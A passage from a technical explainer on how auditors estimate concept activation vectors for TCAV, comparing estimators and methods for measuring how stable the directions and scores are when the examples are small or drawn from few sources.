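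*Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) applied this kind of control, known as a permutation test, to concept classifiers for networks that recognise digits, abnormal heartbeats and bird species. All the classifiers passed at the 5% level except some for bird concepts at two of the earlier layers, where the classifiers also did poorly on new pictures. But of the 112 bird concepts, five or six would be expected to pass by chance at a layer that represented none of them. Passing also shows only that the examples with and without the concept differ in some way, which may not be the concept itself.

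### Why the best separator can miss the concept

A classifier can sort every new picture correctly and still give the wrong concept direction. For example, suppose a layer has two numbers, x₁ = c + n and x₂ = n, where c is 1 if the picture shows the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and n is noise that varies independently of the concept. Adding the concept to a picture raises x₁ by 1 and leaves x₂ unchanged, so the concept direction is (1, 0).

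Because x₁ − x₂ = c, the weights (1, −1) cancel the noise and classify every picture correctly, whereas a classifier that used only x₁ would make mistakes. Given enough examples, an SVM or a weakly penalised logistic regression tends towards these weights. The classifier's CAV therefore lies 45 degrees away from the concept direction (1, 0), since the cosine of the angle between (1, −1) and (1, 0) is 1/√2.

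An error of this size can reverse a finding. Suppose the rest of the network computes the logit as x₁ + 2x₂. Adding the concept raises this logit by 1. But the sensitivity along the classifier's CAV is (1 − 2)/√2 = −0.71 for every input, so the TCAV score is 0 and the auditor would report that the concept lowers the logit.

With enough examples, the noise averages out and the difference of means tends towards (1, 0), but with few examples some noise remains. If n has a standard deviation of 1 and M = N = 10, the average noise in the two sets typically differs by about 0.45, which rotates the difference of means by 17 or 39 degrees, depending on which set has the higher average. With 100 examples in each set, the typical error is 7 to 9 degrees.

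Pahde and colleagues prove a more general version, in which each entry of the activation also has its own noise. If the shared noise has variance 1 and the separate noise has variance s², the best weights in the case above are (1, −1/(1 + s²)). The angle is 45 degrees without separate noise, 27 degrees when s² = 1, and 11 degrees when s² = 4. The classifier's direction is therefore least accurate when the entries vary together most closely.

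Differences in scale cause a similar error. Suppose the concept adds 1 to each of two activations and the classifier's weights are (1, 1), which matches the concept's direction exactly. Multiplying the first activation by ten changes the concept's direction to (10, 1), but logistic regression without a penalty would then give weights of (0.1, 1), 79 degrees away. Pahde and colleagues found that rescaling the activations before fitting brought the classifiers' CAVs closer to the true direction, but the difference of means was closer still with every rescaling they tried.

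All of this assumes that the noise is unrelated to the concept labels. The difference of means does not separate the concept from features that accompany it, such as the animals in a set of striped animals.

### Tests with a known concept direction

To measure how much this matters in real networks, Pahde and colleagues used concepts they could switch on and off. They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma pictures in ISIC2019, a collection of 25,331 skin images. In a set of 12,611 X-rays of children's hands, they brightened 20% of the pictures in one of five age groups. They also generated artificial birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape. All other parts were random. For each picture, the true direction is the activation with the concept minus the activation without it.

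In VGG16, an image network with 13 convolutional layers, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the SVM at every layer and on all three datasets, although the SVM was better at telling pictures with the concept from pictures without it. The difference of means also held up better with fewer or partly mislabelled timestamp examples. This makes sense because ordinary pictures mislabelled as concept examples shorten the difference of means but on average don't change its direction. These pictures lie on the wrong side of the SVM's boundary, where examples influence the SVM most.

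On the artificial birds, the TCAV score for a class's defining part should be far from 0.5, because only that part identifies the class. The difference of means gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0. The classifiers gave scores closer to 0.5 in both networks, although most sorted more than 90% of new pictures correctly. In ResNet18, all the estimators reached the maximum distance. Distance from 0.5 is a lenient measure because it treats scores of 0 and 1 as equally good. Maps of where the sensitivity came from showed some reversed signs. When VGG16's CAV came from an SVM, some birds with a defining wing had small negative values scattered across the picture that outweighed the positive ones on the wing.

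Pahde and colleagues also used the CAVs to remove shortcuts. They retrained each network with a penalty on its squared sensitivity along the CAV, then measured its accuracy on test pictures that all contained the artifact. The closer the CAV is to the artifact's real direction, the more accuracy the network should recover.

| Network | Artifact | No correction | SVM | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
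|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Timestamp | 28% | 36% | 37% | 69% |
| VGG16 | Brightness | 50% | 70% | 63% | 75% |
| ResNet50 | Timestamp | 51% | 68% | 69% | 71% |
| ResNet50 | Brightness | 48% | 55% | 55% | 59% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Timestamp | 55% | 65% | 67% | 72% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Brightness | 46% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Vision transformer | Timestamp | 67% | 61% | 72% | 73% |
| Vision transformer | Brightness | 38% | 48% | 62% | 61% |

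The difference of means did best or tied for best in seven of the eight tests, but its lead was large only for the timestamp in VGG16. In the other tests it was at most five points ahead of the better classifier. For band-aids, which are a real artifact in the skin images, accuracy was almost the same with every estimator. The results also depend on details of the correction. In an earlier version of *Navigating Neural Space*, the brightness test on EfficientNet-B0 gave 50% with the SVM and 61% with the difference of means, but both reach 75% in the published version. The uncorrected network scored 46% in both versions, so the change probably comes from how the researchers ran the correction.

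Wenkmann and Garreau, by contrast, report that the different methods gave very similar CAVs in their experiments. Both findings can be true, because a strong penalty pulls logistic regression towards the difference of means, and Pahde and colleagues tuned their classifiers on validation data, which selects for how well they separate the pictures, not how accurate their direction is. An auditor can check whether the methods agree in her own case in seconds by computing the angle between their two CAVs.

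On balance, the difference of means is the better default for a TCAV score, since the score depends on the direction and not on how well a classifier sorts pictures. The tests may make this method look somewhat better than it is, because a timestamp looks nearly the same in every picture. Stripes may change the activation differently on a zebra than on a shirt, in which case there is no single true direction to recover.

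### Concepts that no plane separates

Crabbé and van der Schaar give an example in which no single direction works. A network may keep zebras, tigers, lions and cows in four separate clusters, for example with zebras at (1, 1), tigers at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). No straight line has both striped animals on one side and both plain ones on the other. The striped and plain animals also have the same mean, (0, 0), so the true difference of means is zero, and any difference found in a sample is noise.

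Their alternative, the concept activation region, is the part of the activation space where concept examples are denser than references:

ρ(a) = (1/M) Σ κ(a, concept example) − (1/N) Σ κ(a, reference example)

The kernel κ is large for activations that are close together and small for those far apart. With κ = exp(−distance²/4), ρ is 0.20 at the zebras and tigers and −0.20 at the lions and cows, so its sign classifies all four correctly. In practice, the method fits an SVM with such a kernel, which does a similar job using only some of the examples. The TCAR score of a class is the share of its inputs whose activations fall inside the region.

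With 200 concept examples and 200 references per concept, the regions classified new inputs more accurately than linear classifiers did, especially at later layers. TCAR scores also tracked much more closely than TCAV scores the actual share of a class's inputs that show the concept. The correlations with that share were 1.00 for TCAR and 0.60 for TCAV on digits, 0.99 and 0.74 on heartbeats, and 0.86 and 0.52 on birds.

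This comparison is unfair to TCAV, which is meant to measure how the output responds to a concept, not how common the concept is. The TCAR score uses no gradient, so it can't replace a sensitivity score in an audit for shortcuts.

Concept regions are also hard to use with small sets. The auditor needs held-out examples to choose how quickly the kernel κ falls with distance. She can't tell from her training examples whether she needs a region, because a plane can always separate 40 points in 2,048 dimensions. She can tell only if a region is clearly more accurate than a linear classifier on held-out examples. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the computing time grows with the square of N, though this matters little for a few hundred examples. Some concepts don't need a curved boundary. Crabbé and van der Schaar used a linear kernel with 250 patients per set for a network that predicts deaths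 from prostate cancer, and the kernel classifier recognised the five cancer grades with 90% to 100% accuracy.

### Choosing an estimator for 10, 30 or 100 examples

At M = 10, the difference of means is the only reasonable choice. It has no settings, and ten examples are too few to choose settings with. A classifier's main advantage is that it can learn which noise to cancel, but it can't do this reliably from ten examples, and its result still depends on λ. A strongly penalised logistic regression would give nearly the same vector as the difference of means, so it wouldn't be a useful check. The direction may still be tens of degrees off, and someone should look at all ten pictures because each contributes a tenth of the concept mean, even if it is unusual.

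At M = 30, the auditor can fit a classifier as well as the difference of means, and use cross-validation and shuffled labels to test whether the layer separates the two sets at all. Logistic regression and the SVM are both good for this, but logistic regression is slightly more convenient because varying λ moves its direction gradually from the difference of means towards the SVM's, so she can see whether the TCAV score changes. If the score changes, she should report it at both ends of that range; otherwise, the choice of estimator has little bearing on the finding.

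At M = 100, the auditor can hold back 30 concept examples and fit on the other 70. A classifier is the better choice for the direction if she knows of a feature that accompanies the concept and has enough counterexamples in both sets. Without those counterexamples, the difference of means is still preferable for the score, and FastCAV can refit it hundreds of times quickly. A concept activation region is worth trying if the concept clearly comes in several kinds, although 100 examples is only half the number Crabbé and van der Schaar used.

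## Measuring how far the direction moves when the examples change

Once an auditor has chosen an estimator, she can measure how much her CAV changes when she uses different pictures. Rane and colleagues count this instability as one of two problems with CAV-based scores. The other is the correlations that distorted the scores in their skin-cancer audit. Instability is easier to measure, because she only has to repeat the analysis with new examples. But the result depends heavily on which examples she replaces, and most published measurements come from replacing only the references.

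### CAV variance

Wenkmann and Garreau measure instability by the variance of each of the CAV's d entries over many redraws. The CAV variance is the sum of these variances:

Var(v) = Var(v₁) + Var(v₂) + … + Var(v_d)

The CAV variance is the average squared distance between a redrawn CAV and the average of all redraws, and it is zero only if every redraw gives the same vector. For example, three redraws in a layer with d = 2 might give (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0). The sample variance is 0.04 for the first entries and 0.173 for the second, which add up to a CAV variance of 0.213.

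If every CAV has length 1, the average cosine similarity between two redraws is 1 minus the CAV variance. The three pairs above have similarities of 0.96, 0.8 and 0.6, which average 0.787.

The variances of unscaled CAVs are hard to compare because they depend on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions. Multiplying every activation by ten multiplies the variance of a difference of means by a hundred without changing its direction. An auditor should therefore scale CAVs to length 1, or divide the variance by the squared length, before comparing two layers or two estimators.

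### More references for the same concept set

Because references are so much easier to find than concept examples, Wenkmann and Garreau keep the M concept examples fixed and let N grow. They prove that the CAV from penalised logistic regression settles on a limiting vector v∞ with an error that is approximately normal:

√N · (v_N − v∞) → Normal(0, Σ)

The covariance matrix Σ does not depend on N, so for large N the CAV variance is about tr(Σ)/N, where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Using ten times as many references reduces the variance to a tenth and the typical distance from v∞ to about a third. The paper has similar results for the SVM and concept activation regions. For the difference of means, the variance is exactly tr(Σ₀)/N for every N, where Σ₀ is the covariance matrix of the reference activations.

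The proof for logistic regression rests on four assumptions.

- The references surround the average concept activation, so that some of them lie beyond it in every direction.
- The classifier's constant b falls at the right rate to offset the growing surplus of references.
- The fitted weights converge to a single vector as N grows.
- Extremely large activations are rare enough, which is true if activations are bounded or normally distributed.

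To turn the result into a statement about variance, Wenkmann and Garreau also assume that occasional extreme fits don't dominate the average.

The third assumption already states that the CAV converges, so the theorem adds only how fast it converges and the shape of the remaining error. The first assumption looks doubtful in practice, because surrounding a point in d dimensions takes more than d examples, and the image experiments drew on a pool of only 1,000 pictures. This probably matters little, since the penalty keeps the weights finite.

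A formula inside the proof shows where the CAV ends up. Rearranged, it is

v∞ = (M/λ) · (average concept activation − weighted average reference activation)

where a reference with activation z has a weight proportional to exp(v∞ · z), so references that resemble the concept count more. Apart from their number, the concept examples affect the limit only through their average. If that average is off because the 20 striped pictures are unusual, v∞ is off too, and no number of references will correct it.

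### Curves fitted to images, text and tables

To test the theorem, Wenkmann and Garreau varied N from 10 to 300. At each value they fitted 50 CAVs to the same concept set, each with its own references drawn from a larger pool. The pools ranged from 1,000 examples for images to 50,000 for text. They computed the variance of the 50 CAVs and repeated the procedure ten times. They used photographs, film reviews, census records for predicting income, and pictures paired with captions.

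They then fitted a curve of the form a/N + b to the variances. The theorem predicts b = 0, which would make the variance at N = 300 3% of the variance at N = 10. The table shows this ratio as a percentage for each fitted curve. BERT is a language model, used here to classify film reviews.

| Layer | Logistic regression | SVM | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, layer2 | 7.71/N + 0.0999 (14%) | 3.01/N + 0.488 (63%) | 7.24/N + 0.0106 (5%) |
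| ResNet-50, layer3 | 5.58/N + 0.0643 (13%) | 2.12/N + 0.538 (73%) | 4.13/N + 0.0000 (3%) |
| BERT, encoder 2 | 4.02/N + 0.121 (26%) | 2.69/N + 0.215 (46%) | 2.42/N + 0.0000 (3%) |
| BERT, encoder 4 | 4.27/N + 0.0958 (21%) | 3.02/N + 0.298 (51%) | 3.27/N + 0.0000 (3%) |

The difference of means follows the prediction closely in these four layers, but logistic regression follows it only loosely. At layer2, going from 30 to 300 references should cut the variance of logistic regression to a tenth, but on the fitted curve it falls only from 0.357 to 0.126, about a third of its starting value.

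Wenkmann and Garreau conclude that the variance falls roughly as 1/N for every estimator, but their own curves for the SVM don't show this over the range they tested. At layer2, the SVM's fitted variance is 0.52 with 100 references and 0.50 with 300, so tripling the references barely reduces it. Their theorem for the SVM may still hold at a much larger N, but that is little help to an auditor who uses the original TCAV software with its default SVM.

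The fitted b can be positive even when the variance has no floor. On the income data, b was 0.209 for the difference of means for the concept "male" at one layer, although the exact formula for that estimator has no floor. Scaling the CAVs to length 1 can produce such a curve, because the variance then can't exceed 1 and flattens out at small N. Randomness in the fitting software is another possible cause of a positive b. An auditor can check for it by refitting the CAV ten times to the same examples, since any variation in the direction then can't come from sampling.

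Repeated draws from a pool of 1,000 reference pictures measure how far CAVs scatter around the result for the whole pool, but not how far the pool is from pictures in general. For a difference of means, the variance this leaves out is tr(Σ₀)/1,000, which is small next to the tr(Σ₀)/10 from using 10 references but almost a third of the tr(Σ₀)/300 from using 300.

### Layers, scaling and penalties

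Wenkmann and Garreau used the income network to test whether the results depend on the details of the fit. They compared three layers, three ways of scaling the activations (none, dividing by the largest absolute value, and standardising each entry), three penalty strengths and three optimisers (the algorithms that improve the weights step by step). The variance fell as N grew in every case, but its size differed, especially between layers. Changing the random starting point made almost no difference, which suggests that the references caused most of the variation.

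Because of these differences, they advise recalibrating the number of references for each new network, layer and implementation. An auditor can't apply the table's 7.71/N + 0.0999 to a skin-lesion model.

CAVs vary less under stronger penalties at least partly because the penalty shortens the weight vector, which lowers its variance even if its direction moves just as much. When λ is already large, doubling it halves the vector's length and cuts the variance to a quarter without steadying the direction. Stronger penalties probably do steady the direction somewhat, since they pull logistic regression towards the difference of means, but measuring how much requires comparing vectors of equal length.

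### What the fixed concept set hides

The theorem and the curves show only how much the CAV would change if the auditor kept the same concept pictures but drew new references. A regulator is more likely to ask whether another auditor, who collected their own striped pictures, would get the same direction.

In an appendix, Wenkmann and Garreau keep the reference procedure fixed, draw concept sets of different sizes M from one pool, and refit the CAV. Larger concept sets gave steadier CAVs for all four types of data. They report this as a trend, without fitted curves, and warn that a larger set can still represent the concept poorly.

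The pool of concept pictures limits this experiment more than it limits the reference experiment. According to Captum's *TCAV Image*, a tutorial for a software library that explains neural networks, Broden has 120 pictures for each of the three concepts in the image tests (striped, zigzagged and dotted). Two random sets of 60 from this pool share 30 pictures on average. If no picture appears twice in a set, this overlap halves the variance of the concept average, and at M = 120 the variance would be zero because there is only one possible set. The results would therefore seem to improve as M approaches 120, even if the 120 pictures are a poor sample of striped things.

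### The variance when both sets change

For the difference of means, it is easy to calculate what happens when both sets are new. Write Σc for the covariance matrix of the concept activations. The average of M independent activations has the covariance matrix Σc/M, and the average of N references has Σ₀/N. The two sets are independent of each other, so the covariance of their difference is the sum of the two, as Schnoor and colleagues set out in 2025. Taking the trace gives the CAV variance:

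Var(v) = tr(Σc)/M + tr(Σ₀)/N

As N grows with M fixed, the reference term shrinks but the concept term does not, so the variance cannot fall below tr(Σc)/M. Wenkmann and Garreau's formula for the difference of means is the same except that it omits the concept term, because they treat the concept pictures as fixed.

Schnoor and colleagues (2026) also write that the CAV variance falls as 1/N, but their N is the total number of examples in the concept and reference sets, both of which they treat as random. The variance falls at that rate only if the concept set grows along with the reference set. An auditor who reads "1/N" in both papers could easily and wrongly conclude that adding reference examples is enough.

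The formula also helps in choosing the size of the reference set. If the two traces are equal, ten references per concept picture bring the variance to within 10% of its minimum for that concept set, and a hundred bring it to within 1%. Random pictures usually vary more than pictures of one concept, so tr(Σ₀) may well be larger. If it is twice as large, getting within 10% of the minimum takes twenty references per concept picture.

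### A case with 20 concept pictures

Suppose both traces are 100, the squared distance between the true concept mean and the true reference mean is 10, and the auditor has M = 20 concept pictures and N = 200 references. The concept pictures contribute 100/20 = 5 to the variance, and the references contribute 100/200 = 0.5. The expected squared length of the CAV is 10 + 5 + 0.5 = 15.5.

Suppose she repeats the analysis with new references and the same 20 concept pictures. Both CAVs contain the true difference and the same error from the concept pictures. Their expected dot product is therefore 10 + 5 = 15, and their cosine similarity is about 15/15.5 = 0.97, which is an angle of about 15 degrees. If she redraws both sets, the two CAVs share only the true difference, and the similarity drops to about 10/15.5 = 0.65, or about 50 degrees.

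| M | N | Variance from concept set | Variance from references | Cosine, new references only | Cosine, both sets new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.997 | 0.66 |
| 80 | 200 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| 80 | 2,000 | 1.25 | 0.05 | 0.996 | 0.88 |

Raising N from 200 to 2,000 makes the CAV look almost perfectly stable when an auditor redraws only the references, but it raises the similarity between two independent audits by only one or two hundredths. Raising M to 80 increases that similarity to 0.85. It also slightly lowers the similarity between CAVs that differ only in their references, from 0.97 to 0.96, because the two CAVs then share less error.

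The check with new references can give a high similarity even when there is no concept. Suppose the 20 "concept" pictures were a random sample like the references, so that the true difference was zero. The similarity would be zero with both sets new, but 5/5.5 = 0.91 with only the references new, because all the CAVs would point towards chance features of the same 20 pictures.

Each CAV is closer to the true direction than to a CAV from another run, because the true direction contains no error. Its expected cosine with the true direction is the square root of the cosine between two independent runs. Here the cosine between runs is 0.65, so the expected cosine with the true direction is √0.65 ≈ 0.80, an angle of about 37 degrees.

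These figures are approximations that work well when the scatter is spread over many directions. If most of it lies along a few directions, such as one separating indoor from outdoor scenes, the average may be similar, but individual pairs of runs will vary much more around it.

### Estimating the movement from one small set

An auditor with 20 concept pictures can't collect ten more sets to see what happens. For a difference of means, she can estimate the answer from the pictures she has. She estimates tr(Σc) by adding up the squared distances of the concept activations from their average and dividing by M − 1, does the same for the references, and computes

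expected cosine with both sets new ≈ 1 − (tr(Σc)/M + tr(Σ₀)/N) / ‖v‖²

where ‖v‖ is the length of her CAV before scaling. In the worked case this is 1 − 5.5/15.5 = 0.65. It takes a few seconds and no refitting.

A classifier has no such simple formula, so the auditor has to refit it to altered versions of her data. She can alter the data in several ways, and each builds in its own level of agreement between the refitted directions. The table gives the expected cosines for a difference of means, both in the worked case and for 20 random pictures labelled as a concept.

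| Check | Worked case | No real concept |
|---|---|---|
| Both sets new (the target) | 0.65 | 0 |
| Leave out one concept picture, compare with the full CAV | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Leave out a random 20% of both sets, compare pairs of runs | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Bootstrap both sets, compare with the full CAV | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Bootstrap both sets, compare pairs of runs | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Split both sets into halves, compare the halves | 0.48 | 0 |

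To bootstrap the CAV, the auditor draws 20 pictures with replacement from her 20 concept pictures, so some appear more than once and others not at all. She resamples the references the same way, refits the CAV, and repeats the whole procedure 500 times. The variance of the 500 CAVs is a good estimate of how much the CAV would vary with new examples, though at M = 20 it understates the concept term by about 5%.

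The cosine similarities between bootstrap CAVs are too high because every bootstrap sample is drawn from the same 20 pictures and shares their error. If p is the average similarity between pairs of bootstrap CAVs, a better estimate for new examples is 2 − 1/p. With p = 0.75 this gives 0.67, close to the target of 0.65. The correction is derived for CAVs computed as a difference of means and is only a rough guide for those from a classifier. A bootstrap sample of 20 has only about 13 different pictures, and an SVM learns nothing from the duplicates.

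*Molecules Meet Language* (2026), a study of directions that stand for chemical properties inside a network, compared 100 bootstrap directions with the original one and found median cosines near 1 for nearly all properties. Values that high are convincing under any correction. The CAV in the worked case would turn by 50 degrees in a new audit, even though its average cosine of 0.86 would look respectable in the same kind of plot.

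*RAPTOR* (2026), which fits concept directions in language models, fits each direction 20 times, leaving out a random 20% of the labelled examples each time, and averages the absolute cosine over all pairs of the resulting directions. The paper uses this average to compare methods on the same data, which is fair. But it would mislead an auditor who used it to judge how reliable one direction is from a small set of examples, because any two runs share most of their examples. Even on pure noise, directions computed as a difference of means score 0.80.

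Leaving out one picture at a time is more useful for finding unusual pictures than for judging stability. In the worked case, removing a typical concept picture turns the CAV by only about 7 degrees, so the auditor should inspect any picture whose removal turns it by 20 degrees. Adding up the squared shifts from all M removals and multiplying by (M − 1)/M also gives an estimate of the concept term of the variance. For a difference of means, this exactly equals the earlier estimate of tr(Σc)/M. The method works badly for an SVM, because removing a picture far from the boundary doesn't change the CAV.

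In a split-half check, the auditor randomly divides each set of pictures into two halves, fits a CAV to each half, and computes the cosine between the two CAVs. Because the halves share no pictures, directions that reflect only noise have an average cosine of zero, which makes this the easiest check to interpret. In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) use this check to test whether artificial concept pictures vary as much as real ones. They compare CAVs from two separate subsets of the same concept and increase the subset size up to half of the 50 to 120 real pictures per concept.

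The drawback is that each half has only half the data. The cosine r between the halves therefore understates the stability of the full CAV. Psychologists have the same problem when they split a questionnaire in two, and their usual correction, the Spearman–Brown formula, also works for the difference of means:

cosine for the full sets ≈ 2r / (1 + r)

With r = 0.48, the formula gives 0.65. A single split is very noisy with ten pictures per half, so she should average r over at least a hundred random splits before applying the formula. She must also split the references, because using the same ones in both halves raises the corrected value to 0.68 in the worked case and would raise it much further with only 20 shared references.

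### Pictures from few sources

All of these methods treat the pictures as independent draws from the world. Pictures from one hospital share a camera, lighting and a type of patient, and so resemble each other more than pictures from different hospitals. Suppose that 30 of the concept trace of 100 comes from differences between hospitals and 70 from differences between pictures within a hospital. With M pictures spread evenly over G hospitals, the concept term becomes

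30/G + 70/M

With 20 pictures from 20 hospitals this is 5, as before. With 20 pictures from two hospitals it is 15 + 3.5 = 18.5. An auditor who repeated the study at two other hospitals could expect a cosine of only 10/(10 + 18.5 + 0.5) = 0.34. But the bootstrap and the split halves, even with their corrections, would still give about 0.83, because all the resampled sets mix pictures from the same two hospitals.

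Adding pictures from the same two hospitals widens the gap between the reported figure and the true one. With 2,000 pictures, the reported figure would be 0.98 and the true one 0.39. With only 20 pictures from ten hospitals, the true figure would be 0.59, so a small set from many hospitals is better than a large one from two.

The remedy is to resample hospitals instead of pictures. In the bootstrap, the auditor draws whole hospitals with replacement. When leaving examples out, she omits one hospital at a time, and when splitting the examples in half, she keeps each hospital's pictures together. The same applies to patients with several pictures, and to photographers or websites. Eight or ten sources give a usable estimate. With two, the estimate is barely usable, since half of the bootstrap samples would consist of one hospital drawn twice. With one source, she can't estimate the variation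 between sources and has to say so in her finding.

An auditor with two large sources can directly compare the directions they produce, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did with ADE20k and Pascal. Comparing directions from split halves of each dataset would have shown how much of the difference between the two datasets' directions was sampling error. If the corrected split-half cosines were 0.5 in both datasets, sampling error alone would limit the cosine between the datasets to about √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. The average cosine they found, less than 0.09, would then still point to a real difference between the sources.

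Resampling cannot reveal an accidental feature that all the examples share. If every picture in a set meant to show stripes also shows an animal, the direction may reflect animals as well as stripes, and resampling the pictures won't expose this. *Molecules Meet Language* gives the same warning about its chemical directions, which stayed stable under resampling but might still reflect properties that correlate with the labelled one.

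With 30 concept pictures, an auditor can reasonably start by counting the independent sources, then choose N at about ten to twenty times M. She then bootstraps both sets by source, using the same estimator and penalty search that she will use for the score, and checks the result against split halves. Leaving out one picture and one source at a time shows her which examples to inspect. Her report should give the cosine with only the references new alongside the estimate with both sets new, each with the number of sources behind it, because a reader who sees only "0.97 over 50 runs" will assume that both sets were new.

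## Scoring the model's sensitivity to the concept

Once an auditor knows how far her CAV would turn if she redrew the examples, she can compute the sensitivity score of every picture in the class. The TCAV score is the fraction of pictures whose sensitivity score is positive, and it can change a lot even when the CAV is stable. In the worked case with three zebras, turning the CAV by three degrees moves the TCAV score from 2/3 to 1/3. In other cases, the CAV can turn by 50 degrees and leave the TCAV score almost unchanged.

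### Borderline inputs

A picture's sensitivity score is positive if the angle between its gradient and the CAV is less than 90 degrees, and negative if it is more. Suppose the angle is 87.1 degrees in a layer with d = 2,048. Turning the CAV three degrees directly away from the gradient makes the score negative. But turning it 50 degrees in a random direction changes the sign only about 3% of the time, because almost all of the movement is perpendicular to the gradient. The CAV variance adds up movement in all d dimensions, whereas the TCAV score depends only on movement along the gradients of the class's pictures.

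Write g for a picture's gradient and C for the covariance matrix of the CAV over redraws of both sets. The variance of the picture's sensitivity score is then

τ² = gᵀCg

Let μ be the picture's average sensitivity over all redraws of the examples, taken here as its true sensitivity, and let τ be the standard deviation over those redraws. If the score is normally distributed, a single CAV gives it the wrong sign with probability Φ(−|μ|/τ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The sign is wrong about 2% of the time when |μ|/τ = 2, and about 34% of the time for a borderline picture with |μ|/τ = 0.4. Since τ is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, raising the ratio from 0.4 to 2 takes 25 times as many concept and non-concept examples, so an auditor with 20 concept pictures would need 500.

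Wenkmann and Garreau point out that the signs of some sensitivity scores may never stabilize, however many references are used. The variance of a score falls as 1/N with the number of references N, like that of the CAV. But if a picture's sensitivity along the limiting CAV is exactly zero, the sign of its score depends entirely on the remaining noise, however small.

How much the TCAV score varies depends on whether the sensitivity scores of borderline pictures change sign together. Suppose 30 out of 100 zebra pictures are borderline, each with an even chance of a positive score. If their signs change independently, the standard deviation of the TCAV score is 0.03. If they all change together, it is 0.15. If each pair of sensitivity scores has a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.09, and using 1,000 zebra pictures instead of 100 barely lowers it. Some correlation is likely, because the sensitivity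 scores are all calculated with the same CAV and zebra pictures tend to have similar gradients.

The most extreme case is a layer followed only by a linear map, where the sensitivities of all examples in the class change sign together. The variance of the score can then reach 0.25, which Schnoor and colleagues note is the maximum for any score between 0 and 1.

### How much the scores vary

Wenkmann and Garreau also measured the variance of the TCAV scores in their experiments with new references and a fixed concept set. As with the CAVs, they fitted curves of the form a/N + b. The table shows some of these curves and the standard deviations they imply. The SVM curves for the income model are for the concept "female".

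| Model and layer | Estimator | Fitted variance | Standard deviation, N = 10 | Standard deviation, N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, layer2 | Logistic regression | 0.0396/N + 0.0013 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-50, layer2 | SVM | 0.0168/N + 0.0031 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| ResNet-50, layer2 | Difference of means | 0.0429/N + 0.0003 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| BERT, encoder 4 | Logistic regression | 0.329/N + 0.0226 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
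| BERT, encoder 4 | SVM | 0.235/N + 0.0368 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| BERT, encoder 4 | Difference of means | 0.449/N + 0.0000 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Income, input layer | SVM | 0.581/N + 0.0712 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Income, input layer | Difference of means | 1.06/N + 0.0209 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Income, first hidden layer | SVM | 1.53/N + 0.0533 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Income, first hidden layer | Difference of means | 1.81/N + 0.0003 | 0.43 | 0.08 |

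At the income model's input layer, the SVM's scores vary widely between runs even with 300 references. Their standard deviation is about 0.27, compared with 0.30 with 30 references, so one run could easily give 0.7 and the next 0.4 with the same model and concept examples. The image network's scores vary much less, with standard deviations of 0.06 or less for 300 references.

Wenkmann and Garreau write that in most settings the variance of the score stays roughly constant while that of the CAV falls, and they attribute this largely to borderline inputs. Judging by their curves, another cause may be that some of the CAVs haven't settled. At the income model's input layer, the variance of the SVM's CAV for "female" is still 0.61 at N = 300. For the difference of means it is 0.05, and the scores are much steadier too. Each estimator has its own limiting CAV and so its own borderline inputs,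 which may explain part of the difference. But for the variance of the score to stay constant after the CAV has settled, a good share of the inputs would need a sensitivity of exactly zero, which seems unlikely when gradients vary from picture to picture.

Stronger penalties also made the TCAV scores steadier in the income network. Shorter weight vectors can't explain this improvement, because the TCAV score doesn't depend on the CAV's length. The steadier scores are therefore better evidence than the lower CAV variance that penalties steady the CAV's direction. Adding concept examples reduced the variance of the sensitivity scores for all four types of data, but affected the TCAV scores less regularly.

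### Averaging several runs

The multi-run TCAV score is the average score over several runs, each with new references. Kim and colleagues typically use 500 runs. If the runs are independent, averaging s of them divides the variance by s. Wenkmann and Garreau confirmed the trend on images by dividing 2,000 references among different numbers of runs and finding that the average varied less with more runs. For a fixed number of references, they therefore advise using several runs of modest size to get a stable score, but a single run with all the references to get a stable CAV.

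Their fitted curves show when splitting helps. If R references are divided equally among s runs, each run has R/s references and a variance of a·s/R + b. The variance of the average is

a/R + b/s

Splitting the references across runs therefore reduces only the floor b. With 300 references at the income model's input layer, the SVM's variance is 0.073 for one run and 0.009 for the average of ten runs of 30. For BERT's encoder 4 with the difference of means, which has no floor, the variance is 0.0015 either way. These results strongly support splitting with an SVM but give little reason to do it with a difference of means.

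The runs also all use the same concept pictures, so they are independent only in their references. In the earlier case with 20 concept pictures and 200 references, the concept pictures contributed ten times as much variance as the references. Suppose the same is true along the gradient of a zebra picture whose true sensitivity is zero, and an auditor averages this picture's sign over 50 runs with 200 new references each. If she repeats the whole procedure, the average has a standard deviation of about 0.04 when she keeps the same concept pictures and about 0.43 when each repeat uses new ones. Even 500 runs would not noticeably reduce the 0.43.

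### A smooth score from one CAV

In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor and colleagues advise against splitting the examples. They fit one CAV to all the examples and change the score. α-TCAV replaces each picture's count of 1 or 0 with Φ(αS), where S is the picture's sensitivity and α is a positive number that sets how sharply the count rises from 0 to 1. A picture with a sensitivity near zero then counts as about 0.5, and a small turn of the CAV changes its count only slightly. A very large α gives the ordinary TCAV score, and an α near zero gives every picture a count of about 0.5.

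A single α doesn't suit a whole class, because some pictures' sensitivities are much noisier than others'. The method therefore divides each sensitivity by its own standard deviation over redraws:

t(x) = S(x) / τ(x)

α-TCAV = average of Φ(k · t(x)) over the pictures x in the class

The number k takes over the role of α, and the paper recommends two values for it.

- With k = 1, the score is calibrated. Φ(t) is the probability that the picture's true sensitivity is positive, given the computed one and no prior expectation about its size.
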